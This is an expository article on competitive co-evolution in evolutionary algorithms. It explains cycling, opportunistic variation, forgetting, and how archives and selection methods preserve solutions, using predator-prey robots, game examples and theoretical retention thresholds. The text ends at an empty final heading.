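# Cycling, Forgetting and Opportunism in Competitive Co-evolution, and How Archives and Filtering Counter Them

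## What competitive co-evolution is and why its scores are relative

Competitive co-evolution is a search method in which candidate solutions earn their scores in contests against opponents that are also evolving. Early uses, around 1990, included evolving sorting networks (fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order) and strategies for repeated games. Simulated robots that chase and flee came soon after. Most of the method's problems arise because a candidate's score depends on which opponents it met. The score can therefore change when the candidate hasn't, or stay the same despite a large improvement.

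Competitive co-evolution is a type of evolutionary algorithm, a program modelled on natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a string of numbers or symbols, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It then copies the fitter candidates with small random changes (mutations), drops the less fit ones, and scores the new population. Useful mutations survive into later generations and further mutations build on them, so the process can reach designs that a single random draw would almost never produce. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the programmer writes a fixed scoring rule in advance. In competitive co-evolution, a candidate's score depends instead on how it performs against opponents, which change whenever their own population does.

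### A chase between two robots

Much of the evidence on how to run such a search comes from one test problem, in which a predator robot tries to catch a prey robot. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, simulated two circular robots, each 17 cm across, in a walled square arena 3 m on a side. The predator's goal is to touch the prey as early as possible, and the prey's is to stay free as long as possible. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps at ten steps a second. If the capture comes at step C, the scores are

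F(predator) = (1000 − C) / 1000

F(prey) = 1 − F(predator)

A capture at step 250 therefore gives the predator 0.75 and the prey 0.25, and a prey that is still free at the end scores 1. Nolfi and Pagliuca's equation defines the predator's fitness as the fraction of the episode left after the capture, so faster captures score higher, although their text describes it as the fraction of time the predator needs for the capture.

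Each robot has infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, a camera that picks up the other robot's coloured lights, and sensors for the shade of the floor, which runs from white in the middle to black at the edges. A small neural network with 23 inputs and 25 internal units turns these readings into two commands, one for moving forward or backward and one for turning. The network has a memory of earlier readings, so a robot can react to how its opponent has been moving. Evolution acts on the network's connection weights. The prey's wheels can spin about 18% faster than the predator's (10 against 8.5 radians per second). Nolfi and Pagliuca set this handicap so that neither side would get stuck at the best or worst possible score.

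### One generation, step by step

Take a population of 80 predators and another of 80 prey, all with random weights at the start. One generation of a simple two-population search then goes like this:

1. The program chooses opponents for each predator, say ten of the prey. Pairing everyone with everyone would take 6,400 episodes, so many searches use a sample, or only the best prey of the previous generation.
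2. Each predator plays one episode against each of its ten opponents, and the program records when the capture came, if it came.
3. The predator's fitness is the average of its ten scores.
4. The program keeps the fitter predators and replaces the rest with mutated copies of them.
5. The prey go through the same steps with the predators as opponents.

The individual being scored is the agent and the one it faces is the opponent, so every robot in the example plays both parts. Programs differ in when they carry out the last step. Nolfi and Pagliuca let both sides evolve in parallel, whereas Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, froze one side while the other evolved and then swapped them. Either way, the next generation of predators faces prey that have changed in response to the previous one.

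In a symmetric game, both players have the same goal and the same moves, so only one population is needed and its members can play each other. If each member plays every other member once, a population of N plays N(N − 1)/2 games, or 3,160 for a population of 80.

### Why anyone would give up a fixed score

The simplest reason is that many problems have no known fixed score. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* defines co-evolutionary algorithms as those that address problems for which no function for evaluating a candidate is present or known. To give an absolute score for evading pursuit, for example, somebody would have to write a representative set of pursuers by hand, and writing good pursuers is half of the original problem.

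A second attraction is that the difficulty should adjust itself, without anyone designing a progression. Random prey start against random predators, which are easy to avoid, and the predators become dangerous only as the prey become competent. This works only while the two sides stay close in ability. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) criticised early enthusiasts for overlooking this condition.

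Finally, selection among the opponents favours those that expose an agent's weaknesses. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, measured how much this can matter. Their agents were rules for a cellular automaton, a row of 149 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and update repeatedly according to their near neighbours. A good rule turns the whole row to 1s if it began with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s otherwise. Evolution readily finds a mediocre shortcut, which is to spread a solid block of identical cells. Only 2 of 100 runs got past this shortcut to a high-quality strategy when the rules trained on fresh random rows, compared with 86 of 100 when the starting rows evolved as opponents. The evolved rows contained misleading blocks, such as a run of 1s in a row of mostly 0s, far more often than expected by chance, and these blocks made the shortcut fail.

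That effect is large, and the two set-ups differed only in where the rows came from. But the random rows were fairly easy, because every proportion of 1s was equally likely, and a harder random set might have narrowed the gap. Pagie and Mitchell also found signs that the same exploitation could make the winning rules less general. The better-known success with sorting networks is harder to interpret because, as Miconi points out, its co-evolutionary version also matched opponents by their position on a grid.

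### What a fitness curve leaves out

With a fixed scoring rule, a rising curve means improvement and a flat one means that the search has stalled. With evolving opponents neither inference holds. Suppose, as a toy case, that each robot has a single number for its skill, and that a predator scores 0.5 plus 0.1 for every point by which its skill exceeds the prey's. Both sides start at skill 5, so the predators score 0.5. A hundred generations later, any of the following may have happened:

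| What changed | New predators against new prey (the recorded score) | New predators against old prey | Old predators against new prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sides gained 3 points | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Predators gained 2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Prey lost 2 points | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The recorded score is flat in the first two cases and rises equally in the other two. The prey's curve adds no information, because it is always one minus the predators'. Only the last two columns distinguish the cases, and they require contests between generations that never met during the search. The recorded score is a relative fitness because it depends on the opponents met.

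Simione and Nolfi saw something close to the second row in experiments that ran for 150,000 generations with a method designed to prevent empty gains. The predators' average score against the prey of their own time drifted downwards, which would look like decline on an ordinary fitness curve. But the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and only about 0.25 against the final prey, so the prey had become much harder to catch. The final prey scored about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000 and about 0.75 against the final predators, so the predators had improved too, though less than the prey.

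This masking of change on one side by change on the other is called the Red Queen effect. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that groups of species seem to face about the same risk of extinction however long they have already existed. He proposed that this is because their competitors, predators and parasites keep adapting too. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Miconi points out that, for Van Valen, staying in place meant surviving, which did not rule out long-term improvement. Computing researchers use the term more loosely, and some researchers, including Pagie and Mitchell, use "Red Queen dynamics" to mean that populations oscillate between a few strategies.

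The toy example also assumes that one number can capture skill, which is often false because contests may be intransitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. No ranking of the three then agrees with all the results.

### Four ways an arms race can end

Competitive co-evolution is meant to produce an arms race, in which each side's improvements force further improvements on the other. The idea comes from biology, and its standard treatment is *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979). In a passage that Miconi quotes, Dawkins and Krebs concede that modern predators may catch no more of their prey than predators did 50 million years ago, but suggest that an ancient predator hunting modern prey might resemble "a Spitfire chasing a jet". They also list four ways in which such escalation can end.

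One side may drive the other to extinction. This can't literally happen in a program that keeps its populations at a fixed size, but something close to it can. One side gets so far ahead that it wins every contest, so all its opponents receive the same score and selection can't distinguish between them. Graded scores make this less likely. Miconi never saw it in his experiments with competing virtual creatures, which he credits to scoring functions that still separated bad losers from very bad ones.

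One side may instead reach an optimum and keep the other from reaching its own. Or both may settle at a mutual local optimum, where neither side can improve its strategy by a small change. This outcome is good for flowers and bees, the example Dawkins and Krebs give, but it may be poor for a search, since much stronger strategies can exist a few larger changes away.

The remaining possibility is that the race never settles and the two sides cycle, dropping strategies and later returning to similar ones. According to Nolfi and Pagliuca, early attempts to evolve competing robots consistently produced this result. There was real improvement at first, but then for a long time each side kept finding changes that beat its current opponents and lost to others. On a plot of relative fitness, that period can look just like an arms race.

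### Better against whom?

A sensible test of which individual is better has to compare both against the same set of opponents, because the result of a direct match can mislead. Miconi imagines an individual A that defeats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but hardly anyone running a search would prefer Z.

Write u(a, S) for the average score of agent a against all the opponents in a set S. A new agent is an improvement on its ancestor, relative to S, if

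u(new, S) > u(ancestor, S)

Whether the results are averaged or combined in some other way, the answer depends on the opponent set S. Miconi's three kinds of progress correspond to three choices of S. Local progress is improvement against the current opponents. Historical progress is improvement against the opponents of earlier generations (in his thesis, Miconi also includes the current ones, so that S contains every opponent encountered so far). Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including those that no run has produced.

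Selection directly produces only local progress, because only the current opponents affect who gets copied. Suppose a new predator scores 0.7 against today's prey, where its parent scored 0.5, but scores 0.4 against each of the nine previous generations of prey, where its parent scored 0.6. The program will keep the new predator, even though its average over all ten generations is 0.43 and its parent's was 0.59.

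Similarly, historical progress may not be global. The prey in a run all descend from one starting population, and each succeeded against the predators of its time, so they are a small, biased sample of possible prey. A predator can steadily improve against that whole sample while getting worse against other kinds of prey. There are also too many possible opponents to measure global progress by testing them all. Even in Pagie and Mitchell's task, where an opponent is a row of 149 zeros and ones, there are about 7 × 10^44. In practice, researchers have to estimate global progress using opponents that played no part in the search.

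Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argues that much of the confusion about co-evolution comes from conflating these three notions. He compares inferring global progress from historical progress to the familiar machine learning mistake of testing a system on its training data.

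## How selection for current wins produces cycles and opportunists

A search can improve at every step and still end up where it started. Simione and Nolfi explain how, using two populations and four strategies. Population 1 can play A or D, and population 2 can play B or C. A beats B, C beats A, D beats C, and B beats D. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, population 1 gets these scores:

| Population 1 plays | Against B | Against C | Average |
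|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Population 2 scores one minus these numbers, so B and C also average 0.5. This game is called matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose that population 1 begins with A and population 2 with B.

1. B loses every contest to A. When a mutation turns one B into a C, the mutant wins every contest, and its copies take over population 2.
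2. A now loses every contest to C. A mutant D wins, and its copies take over population 1.
3. C loses to D, but B beats D, so population 2 goes back to B.
4. D loses to B, but A beats B, so population 1 goes back to A.

Each time a population switched, its score rose from 0 to 1, the largest improvement the game allows. But it gained a win against the present opponent by giving up a win against the absent one, so its average against the two stayed at 0.5. This is the simplest form of cycling, and it can continue for as long as the program runs.

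### A better strategy that loses out

No strategy in that game averages more than 0.5, so the cycle only wastes computing time. It does more harm if population 1 has a third strategy, a generalist G that scores 0.7 against both B and C. G is clearly the best agent the search could produce. But when every current opponent plays B, A scores 1.0 and G only 0.7, so copies of A replace G. When every opponent plays C, D replaces G in the same way.

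G can still score highest against a mixture of opponents. Let q be the share of opponents that play B. A then scores q, D scores 1 − q, and G scores 0.7 regardless of q. G therefore scores highest only when q is between 0.3 and 0.7.

Even then, G isn't secure. Once everyone in population 1 plays G, B and C both score 0.3, so selection doesn't keep them in balance. Chance differences in who gets copied can push the share of B above 0.7 or below 0.3, and then A or D invades and the cycle starts again.

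Simione and Nolfi's term for the step from G to A is an opportunistic variation, a change that brings progress against current opponents and regression against others. Write u(a, S), as before, for agent a's average score against the opponents in a set S. Let T be the current opponents and V the others. A change from a to a′ is opportunistic if

u(a′, T) > u(a, T) and u(a′, V) < u(a, V)

When everyone in population 2 plays B, replacing G with A raises the score against T from 0.7 to 1.0 and lowers the score against V from 0.7 to 0. All four switches in the original cycle also fit the definition.

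Under this definition, an opportunistic change can still be an improvement overall. A change that gains 0.3 against half of all opponents and loses 0.1 against the other half is opportunistic, but it raises the average by 0.1. A rule that rejected every opportunistic change would also reject some improvements.

Older papers use "opportunism" more loosely. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon use it to mean that a trivial solution displaces a sophisticated one by exploiting a single weakness. Under Simione and Nolfi's definition, the new strategy can have any level of sophistication, as long as it does worse against the absent opponents. Opportunism can also build up gradually. In his doctoral thesis, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), Cartlidge imagines a population of tennis players whose opponents have slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder keeps helping them win, so power rises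 while agility, accuracy and stamina decline, and the resulting players do badly against a good all-rounder.

### What the game contributes and what selection contributes

Intransitivity is a property of the game, whichever strategies are present. In the four-strategy example, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so no ranking can place every winner above the strategy it beats. Whether a particular change is opportunistic, by contrast, depends on the current opponents.

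Opportunism can arise without an intransitive game. Suppose agent Y scores 0.7 against both B and C, while agent X scores 0.8 against B and 0.55 against C. Both agents beat both opponents, so the results contain no loop. But if B is the only current opponent, selection replaces Y with X, and the average score against B and C falls from 0.7 to 0.675. Miconi and Channon's claim that intransitivity underlies opportunism may hold for their looser sense of the word, but it doesn't hold when intransitivity means a loop in who beats whom.

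An intransitive game doesn't force a search to cycle. If the program scored every member of population 1 against an even mixture of B and C, G would win and stay. Intransitivity makes a cycle possible, and selection against a narrow set of opponents makes the search follow it.

"Narrow" here refers to variety, because eighty opponents that all play B give no more information about C than one does. In one of Simione and Nolfi's experiments, a plain version of co-evolution, all 80 agents met all 80 opponents. Over 150,000 generations, the robots never did significantly better against earlier opponents than against those of their own time. Later robots also did not do significantly better than earlier ones against the final opponents, except in one isolated comparison. With only five runs, the tests could have missed modest progress, and a lack of progress doesn't by itself prove cycling. But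 the results do show that meeting the entire opposing population doesn't guarantee clear progress.

Cycles can also arise without intransitive contests. Cartlidge describes a race in body size, an example he takes from Dawkins and Krebs. Predators grow to swallow their prey, and prey grow to avoid being swallowed, but being large also has disadvantages. Eventually the side that can tolerate more of them outgrows the other. Size then no longer helps the losing side, and selection quickly shrinks it. If both sides later return to their starting sizes, the race may begin again. The disadvantages of size drive this return, and a table of wins and losses would omit them.

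### Why nearby mutations matter

Simione and Nolfi's account depends on B and C being genetically similar, and likewise A and D. Mutation mostly produces slight variants of what a population already contains. If one mutation turns B into C, while a strategy that beats both A and D is ten mutations away, population 2 will almost certainly find C first. Population 1 will then respond, which changes which mutations are useful, so the ten steps towards the better strategy may never all be useful at once.

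Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested how the distance between strategies affects a cycle. They evolved two populations to play rock-paper-scissors for 256 generations and varied how the program encoded the players. In the simple encoding, a player was three numbers adding up to 100, which gave its chances of choosing rock, paper and scissors. Most strategies were only a few mutations apart under this encoding.

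In the run that Cartlidge and Bullock describe, the two populations of 20 cycled at nearly regular intervals. At generation 120, the best player in population B always chose paper. Within five generations, scissors dominated among the best players of population A. Population B then moved to rock, and by generation 140 the best player in population A chose paper 90% of the time. By about generation 165, population B's best player was choosing paper again, with a probability of 91%. Faster mutation or harsher selection generally shortened the cycle.

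The equivalent of G in this game is a player that chooses each move a third of the time, which breaks even against every opponent. The encoding allowed a close approximation (33, 33, 34). But against opponents that favour paper, favouring scissors scores higher, so the populations kept adapting to each other's biases and never settled on the strategy that nobody could exploit.

In the harder encoding, each player was a small machine whose next move depended on its opponent's last one. A single mutation might change the player's whole behaviour or have no visible effect, while a slight adjustment often took several mutations. These machines couldn't play at random, so they couldn't use the break-even strategy, and some instability was to be expected. Adaptation could also be slow. From generation 23 to generation 37 of one run, population A's best players kept playing rock while population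 B's played paper. Switching to scissors would have won at once, but the necessary mutation took 14 generations to appear.

During part of that wait, nearly every member of population A got the same poor score, so selection had nothing to act on and the population drifted at random until a useful mutation appeared. Drift among genetically different players that behave alike adds another delay of unpredictable length. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore expect most cycles to be irregular and cycles with a fixed period to be a rare special case.

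A simulation without mutation supports this explanation. In his thesis, Cartlidge rebuilt Kerr and colleagues' (2002) model of three strains of *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin, one resists it, and one is sensitive to it. The producers kill the sensitive bacteria, the sensitive ones outgrow the resistant ones, and the resistant ones outgrow the producers. All three strains were always present somewhere on the grid, so no population had to wait for a mutation. Within a small patch, the strains replaced one another fairly regularly. The model was also far simpler than the evolving machines in other ways, which may explain some of the difference in regularity.

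Because the period can vary so much, cycling has to be defined by the order in which states recur. Cartlidge and Bullock require a system to return repeatedly to the same or similar states in the same or similar order. When they switched selection off, their machines still revisited old strategies, but in no consistent order. This drift can be hard to distinguish from an irregular cycle in practice. They looked at 22 published CIAO plots, which chart how each generation's champion fares against earlier opponents. None had the even stripes of a regular cycle, and ten had a patchwork that either irregular cycling or drift could produce.

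In an experiment with physical robots, prey returned to a strategy they had earlier abandoned. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, evolved a small wheeled predator with a camera and a prey that was twice as fast but could sense only nearby objects. At generation 13, the prey raced around the arena. By generation 20, it was spinning on the spot and dodging at the last moment, and the predator caught it by circling back to attack again. Predators soon lost the ability to avoid walls, which they hadn't needed for several generations. By generation 22, the prey had gone back to racing along the walls, and predators that missed it crashed.

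The return to racing fits the four-strategy story well. The loss of wall avoidance may not have been strictly opportunistic, since it may have neither helped nor hurt the predators at the time. The run also lasted only 25 generations, enough for a single swing. In simulations of 100 generations, though, Floreano and colleagues found that both sides repeatedly rediscovered the same class of strategies. The best champions appeared around generations 20, 50 and 82, with no upward trend. Each robot faced the champions of the previous ten generations, but this short memory of past opponents wasn't enough to prevent the cycling.

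### Lizards and yeast

The best-known natural example is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, overpower blue males and hold large territories with several females. Yellow males hold no territory and mate in secret with the females of orange males. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each type therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, a cycle described on Barry Sinervo's laboratory page at UC Santa Cruz.

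Sinervo and Lively (1996) followed the three types for six years and found that their shares of the population rose and fell in turn. Each type could spread when rare but could be invaded when common. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) identified the genetic basis of the three colours.

The lizards show that selection for current success can cause a population to cycle. They don't show rediscovery, because all three types persist and only their proportions change. A program with 80 individuals can lose a strategy completely and then have to rediscover it by mutation.

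A yeast experiment addresses more directly whether descendants can be worse than their ancestors. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) studied a population that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. They had frozen samples along the way, so they could grow ancestors in competition with their descendants. Yeast from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the original strain, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than yeast from generation 335. If these gains added up, the late yeast would be about 5% fitter than the original, but it often lost to the original and won only if it started as a large enough share of the mixture.

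The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast and makes its host immune to that toxin. By generation 335, the virus in this population had lost the toxin but still gave immunity. By generation 1,000 it had lost both. No yeast around the late strain produced the toxin any more, so its lack of immunity did no harm until the experimenters reintroduced the ancestor. To check that the virus was the cause, Buskirk and colleagues removed it from the original strain. The late yeast then won by 4.3%, regardless of each strain's starting share.

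This is direct evidence that a series of improvements, each real at the time, can produce a descendant that loses to its distant ancestor. It is a weaker parallel for opportunism, because the yeast gained nothing measurable by losing the toxin or the immunity. Mutant viruses spread because they outcompeted other viruses inside the same cell, while unrelated mutations made the yeast fitter. Buskirk and colleagues note that this differs from the standard picture of an arms race between host and virus.

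It's also unclear how common this outcome is. About half of 142 related populations had lost or weakened their toxin by generation 1,000, and roughly 10% had also lost immunity, so the changes involved in the loop were widespread. But Buskirk and colleagues demonstrated the full loop in only one population. They knew of no other sound example along a single line of descent, and they argue that an earlier report in yeast had probably compared lineages that lived side by side.

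### The case for letting populations cycle

Floreano and colleagues thought it was wrong to judge a return to an old strategy as a failure. They argued that when opponents keep changing unpredictably, there is no fixed optimum to search for ("the optimum is always now"), and evolution should instead produce populations that adapt quickly. In their robot experiments, after the early generations, the champions were nearly always well suited to the opponents they faced at the time.

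Floreano and colleagues had some evidence that changing opponents are useful. In a companion experiment, predators that evolved against a single fixed prey did worse than predators whose prey evolved too. They also tested 4,194,304 variants of the prey's neural network against nine predators from one run. Some kinds of prey did relatively well against all nine, while others lost their advantage when a new predator appeared. They suggest that a changing opponent might therefore eliminate brittle solutions. Both results favour opponents that vary, but opponents can vary without the populations cycling.

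*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) makes a related argument using digital organisms, self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. The predators and prey went through "strategy chases", moving between behaviours that differed in kind but were about equally complex. Wagner and colleagues believe these chases helped intelligent prey to evolve, so change without an obvious direction can evidently be productive. However, a chase may keep reaching new behaviours, unlike a cycle, which by definition returns to old ones.

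The most specific argument for cycles themselves concerns genetic memory. In *Cyclic Incrementality in Competitive Coevolution*, Janssen, Nolfi and colleagues (2016) grouped evolved individuals by their results against past and future opponents. They report switching-genes, which control the type of opponent an individual specialises in. In the four-strategy game, such a gene would let one mutation turn B into C while the genome kept the instructions for both. Population 2 would then carry its old solutions in dormant form and could bring one back quickly instead of evolving it from scratch. That would increase its evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation.

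How this capacity arises is less certain. Janssen and colleagues say they don't yet know how the sudden appearance of switching-genes relates to the gradual growth of adaptability. An earlier Radboud University thesis on the same idea, *The Royal Family* (2012), looked for the effect by randomly mutating individuals from cyclic periods. It found no clear switches, possibly because the mutation method was too crude.

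The value of such a gene depends on what happens after the search. A fast switch between B and C is useful if the population will go on evolving alongside its opponents, as in a model of natural populations or a system that never stops adapting. The switch has no value when one agent is taken from the finished search to face unknown opponents. That agent will never mutate again, so it is stuck with B or C and still averages 0.5.

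An agent in population 1 would suit both purposes if it could recognise its opponent during the contest and respond to B as A would and to C as D would. It would score 1 against both, outscoring even G. *The Royal Family* found signs that a cyclic period can give way to one with such flexible individuals. Cycling could plausibly help them emerge, since a flexible agent only ties with A while all its opponents play B, and gains its advantage when they switch to C. A mix of B and C opponents would give it that advantage immediately, without a cycle.

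## How abilities are forgotten

A population can lose an ability without cycling. The program may have discarded the opponent that would have exposed the loss, or mutation may ruin good individuals faster than selection can copy them.

### The discarded opponent

De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* gives the smallest example of a discarded opponent. Its program ranks agents by dominance. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well against every stored opponent and better against at least one. The program ranks opponents in the same way, by the agents they defeat. To save computing time, it deletes any dominated individual. At the start it stores two opponents, A and B.

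1. The first agent beats A and loses to B.
2. B has now defeated an agent and A hasn't, so B dominates A, and the program deletes A.
3. A second agent arrives, which beats B but would lose to A. Only B is left to test it.
4. Against B, the second agent wins and the first loses. The second agent therefore dominates the first and replaces it.

No agent in the population can beat A any more. If the program had kept both opponents, each agent would have had one win and one loss, and both agents would have survived. An opponent that the current agent beats easily is still informative if a later agent might lose to it, so the program was wrong to treat A as redundant.

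The four results form a loop, the same one as in matching pennies, but a single replacement is enough to lose an ability, even if the search never completes the loop. An ability can also be lost when there is no loop. Suppose an agent beats both A and B, and A is no longer in use. A mutant that beats only B gets the same score as its parent, so chance decides which of them survives.

Whether the replacement in step 4 counts as a loss depends on the goal. Averaged over A and B, the two agents are equally good. But de Jong wanted the search to keep every agent that no other agent dominates, and by that standard the search has lost half of its solution.

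An obvious repair is to keep some dominated individuals in reserve. The program could store the undominated agents as a first layer, then the agents that only the first layer dominates as a second, and so on, along with the opponents that tell all these agents apart. De Jong showed that no fixed number of layers is enough. With two layers, his counterexample works like this:

| What happens | Agents kept | Opponents kept |
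|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 beats nobody, agent 2 beats P, and agent 3 beats P and Q | 2 and 3 | Q |
| Agent 4 arrives, which beats Q and a new opponent R, but not P | 3 and 4 | R |
| Agent 5 arrives, which beats R and a new opponent S, but not P | 4 and 5 | S |

The program drops P in the first row because both remaining agents beat it, so P no longer distinguishes between them. Two arrivals later, the last agent that could beat P is gone. With a hundred layers, the same loss would take a hundred arrivals. De Jong's remedy was an archive that never deletes an informative opponent.

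### Mutation that outruns selection

Even with the right opponents available, descendants may be worse than their ancestors, because most random changes to a good design harm it. De Jong built this into a test problem in which each agent was a set of three numbers and did better by raising all of them. Mutation added a random amount between −0.15 and 0.1, so it lowered the numbers on average. On average over 50 runs, agents evolved by two methods without an archive quickly got worse, while those evolved with the archive kept improving. De Jong argued that selection must be strict and based on informative opponents to counteract such a bias.

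Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, studied how much mutation a search can withstand without losing solutions it has already found. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can save the best candidate it has seen. When fitness is relative, picking the best pair so far takes extra contests and depends on the choice of opponents, so it matters more that the population itself keeps a solution.

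Their theory covers programs that build each generation by repeatedly selecting one predator and one prey from the current populations, mutating both, and putting them in the new populations. Once the new populations are full, the program discards the old ones. The programs keep no archive, and every survivor has to go through mutation. The solution is a strict Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where either side would do worse if it alone changed its strategy.

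Two quantities determine whether the equilibrium lasts:

- γ (gamma) is the share of all possible predator-prey pairs in which both members play their equilibrium strategies. If 75% of the predators and 75% of the prey do so, γ is 0.75 × 0.75, or 9/16.
- q is the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. Suppose that each individual is a string of n bits and that mutation flips each bit with probability χ/n, so that χ (chi) is the average number of flips. An individual then stays unchanged with probability (1 − χ/n)^n, or about e^(−χ), and q is about e^(−2χ).

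An algorithm is γ-stable on a game if, whenever it starts with at least a share γ of its pairs at the equilibrium,

P(the share falls to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations) ≤ e^(−δλ)

Here λ is the population size, and δ is a positive number that doesn't depend on λ. If δ were 0.01, for example, a population of 1,000 would have at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of falling to γ within 22,000 generations. A population of 2,000 would have at most about a 1 in 485 million chance of doing so within about 485 million generations.

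No algorithm of this type can be stable if q, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair intact, is below γ. Even if selection were perfect and picked an equilibrium pair every time, only about a share q of the new pairs would be at the equilibrium, so the share would drop below γ in one generation. (Mutation also creates equilibrium strategies by accident, but very rarely when the strings are long.) At χ = 1, a common default in evolutionary algorithms, q is only 0.135, and perfect selection would keep just 37% of each population at the equilibrium. The equilibrium could persist at that level, so losing stability at a high γ doesn't necessarily mean losing the solution.

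### The threshold for pairwise dominance

Real selection makes mistakes, so it needs q to be well above γ. One method that Benford and Lehre analysed is pairwise dominance selection, which draws two predator-prey pairs at random. It keeps the first pair if neither member would do worse than its counterpart from the second pair against the same opponent. Otherwise it keeps the second pair. On any game with a single strict equilibrium, this method is γ-stable if q is greater than

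q0 = (3√γ − 2γ)^(−2)

At γ = 9/16, the expression in brackets is 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125, so q0 is about 0.79, the lowest value the formula can give. Since q is about e^(−2χ), χ must stay below about 0.118.

When 75% of both populations play the equilibrium, selection raises that share to at least 84.4%. To keep it from falling back below 75% after mutation, at least eight in nine offspring have to be exact copies of their parents.

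Some games do require this. Benford and Lehre constructed one in which both players score 2 if both play the equilibrium or if neither does. If only one plays it, that player scores 1 and the other scores 0. A predator does best to stay at the equilibrium while the prey do, and to leave once they have left. As mutation moves individuals on one side away from the equilibrium, the other side gains less by staying.

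When the solution has the same share s in both populations, selection in this game changes s to s²(3 − 2s) each generation, and mutation multiplies the result by e^(−χ). Starting from 75%, and ignoring chance, the share climbs to about 85% when χ is 0.10. When χ is 0.15, it falls to 53% after seven generations, 18% after eleven, and less than 0.1% after fourteen. This game has no cycle, and a small increase in mutation is enough to wipe out the solution.

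The formula also gives an impossible probability, above 1, whenever γ is below 1/4. So in the worst games, pairwise dominance can't reliably hold an equilibrium at such a low share, including one that has just appeared, however little mutation there is. Benford and Lehre call this perhaps the most important gap for future algorithms to close.

### What larger samples buy

The other method they analysed is tournament selection. The program draws k candidate predators and a sample of prey, and keeps the candidate whose worst result against the sample is best. It then selects a prey in the same way. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a candidate that plays the equilibrium is certain to be chosen over those that don't if at least one sampled opponent also plays it. If half the prey play the equilibrium, a sample of two includes at least one of them 75% of the time,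 and a sample of ten 99.9% of the time.

The thresholds below are calculated from Benford and Lehre's formulas with γ = 1/2. The last column assumes that the program plays every contest afresh.

| Selection method | q must exceed | χ must stay below | Contests per selected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection (theoretical limit) | 0.50 | 0.35 | – |
| Pairwise dominance, any game with a single strict equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.11 | 3 |
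| Pairwise dominance, zero-sum games only | 0.70 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Tournament, 2 candidates and 2 opponents, zero-sum games | 0.67 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Tournament, 10 candidates and 10 opponents, zero-sum games | 0.50 | 0.35 | 200 |

Samples of ten bring the tournament almost to the theoretical limit (0.501 against 0.500), so larger samples would gain almost nothing here. Compared with samples of two, they allow about 70% more mutation but require 25 times as many contests. Storing results can reduce the number of contests. With populations of 80, filling one generation would otherwise take 16,000 contests, but there are only 6,400 possible pairings. The small tournament has only a slight advantage over pairwise dominance when both are used in zero-sum games.

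More candidates per selection also help a rare strategy survive. With k candidates, the program copies an individual at most k times per generation on average, and a fraction e^(−χ) of the copies escape mutation. If k × e^(−χ) is less than 1, the strategy dies out even if it wins every time. This happens when χ exceeds ln k, which is 0.69 for two candidates and 2.30 for ten. Benford and Lehre proved that above this mutation rate, the equilibrium soon nearly disappears from the population in any game over long bit strings with a single solution.

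### Choosing a mutation strength

The same limit applies to finding a solution. Lehre (2022) proved in *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* that when χ is above 0.69, pairwise dominance almost certainly needs time exponential in the string length to reach any fixed solution. With this method, a rate below 0.118 can safely hold an equilibrium that already has 9/16 of the pairs. Between these two rates, the outcome depends on the game.

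A mutation rate can also be too low, because a population that rarely mutates explores little. The theory gives little help in choosing a rate high enough for exploration. Lehre's proof that the search is fast covers only χ below about 0.012 and only some versions of one simple game. In his experiments, the algorithm solved every version with suitable settings, so the narrow range reflects the difficulty of the proof. Benford and Lehre also mention an earlier experiment in which a version of pairwise dominance adjusted its own mutation rate and settled just below the point at which search fails. If that point is 0.69, even perfect selection would keep only a quarter of the pairs at the equilibrium, so a rate that suits exploration may be far too high for retention.

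The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the retention guarantee depends only on how often mutation leaves an individual unchanged, not on how much it changes the others. A program could copy eight of every nine offspring exactly and change the ninth drastically, and q would still be about 0.79. But a program that slightly adjusts every connection weight of every neural network has a q of zero. Its agents might behave almost as before, but a theory that counts exact copies can't show whether they have kept their abilities.

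### How the theory held up

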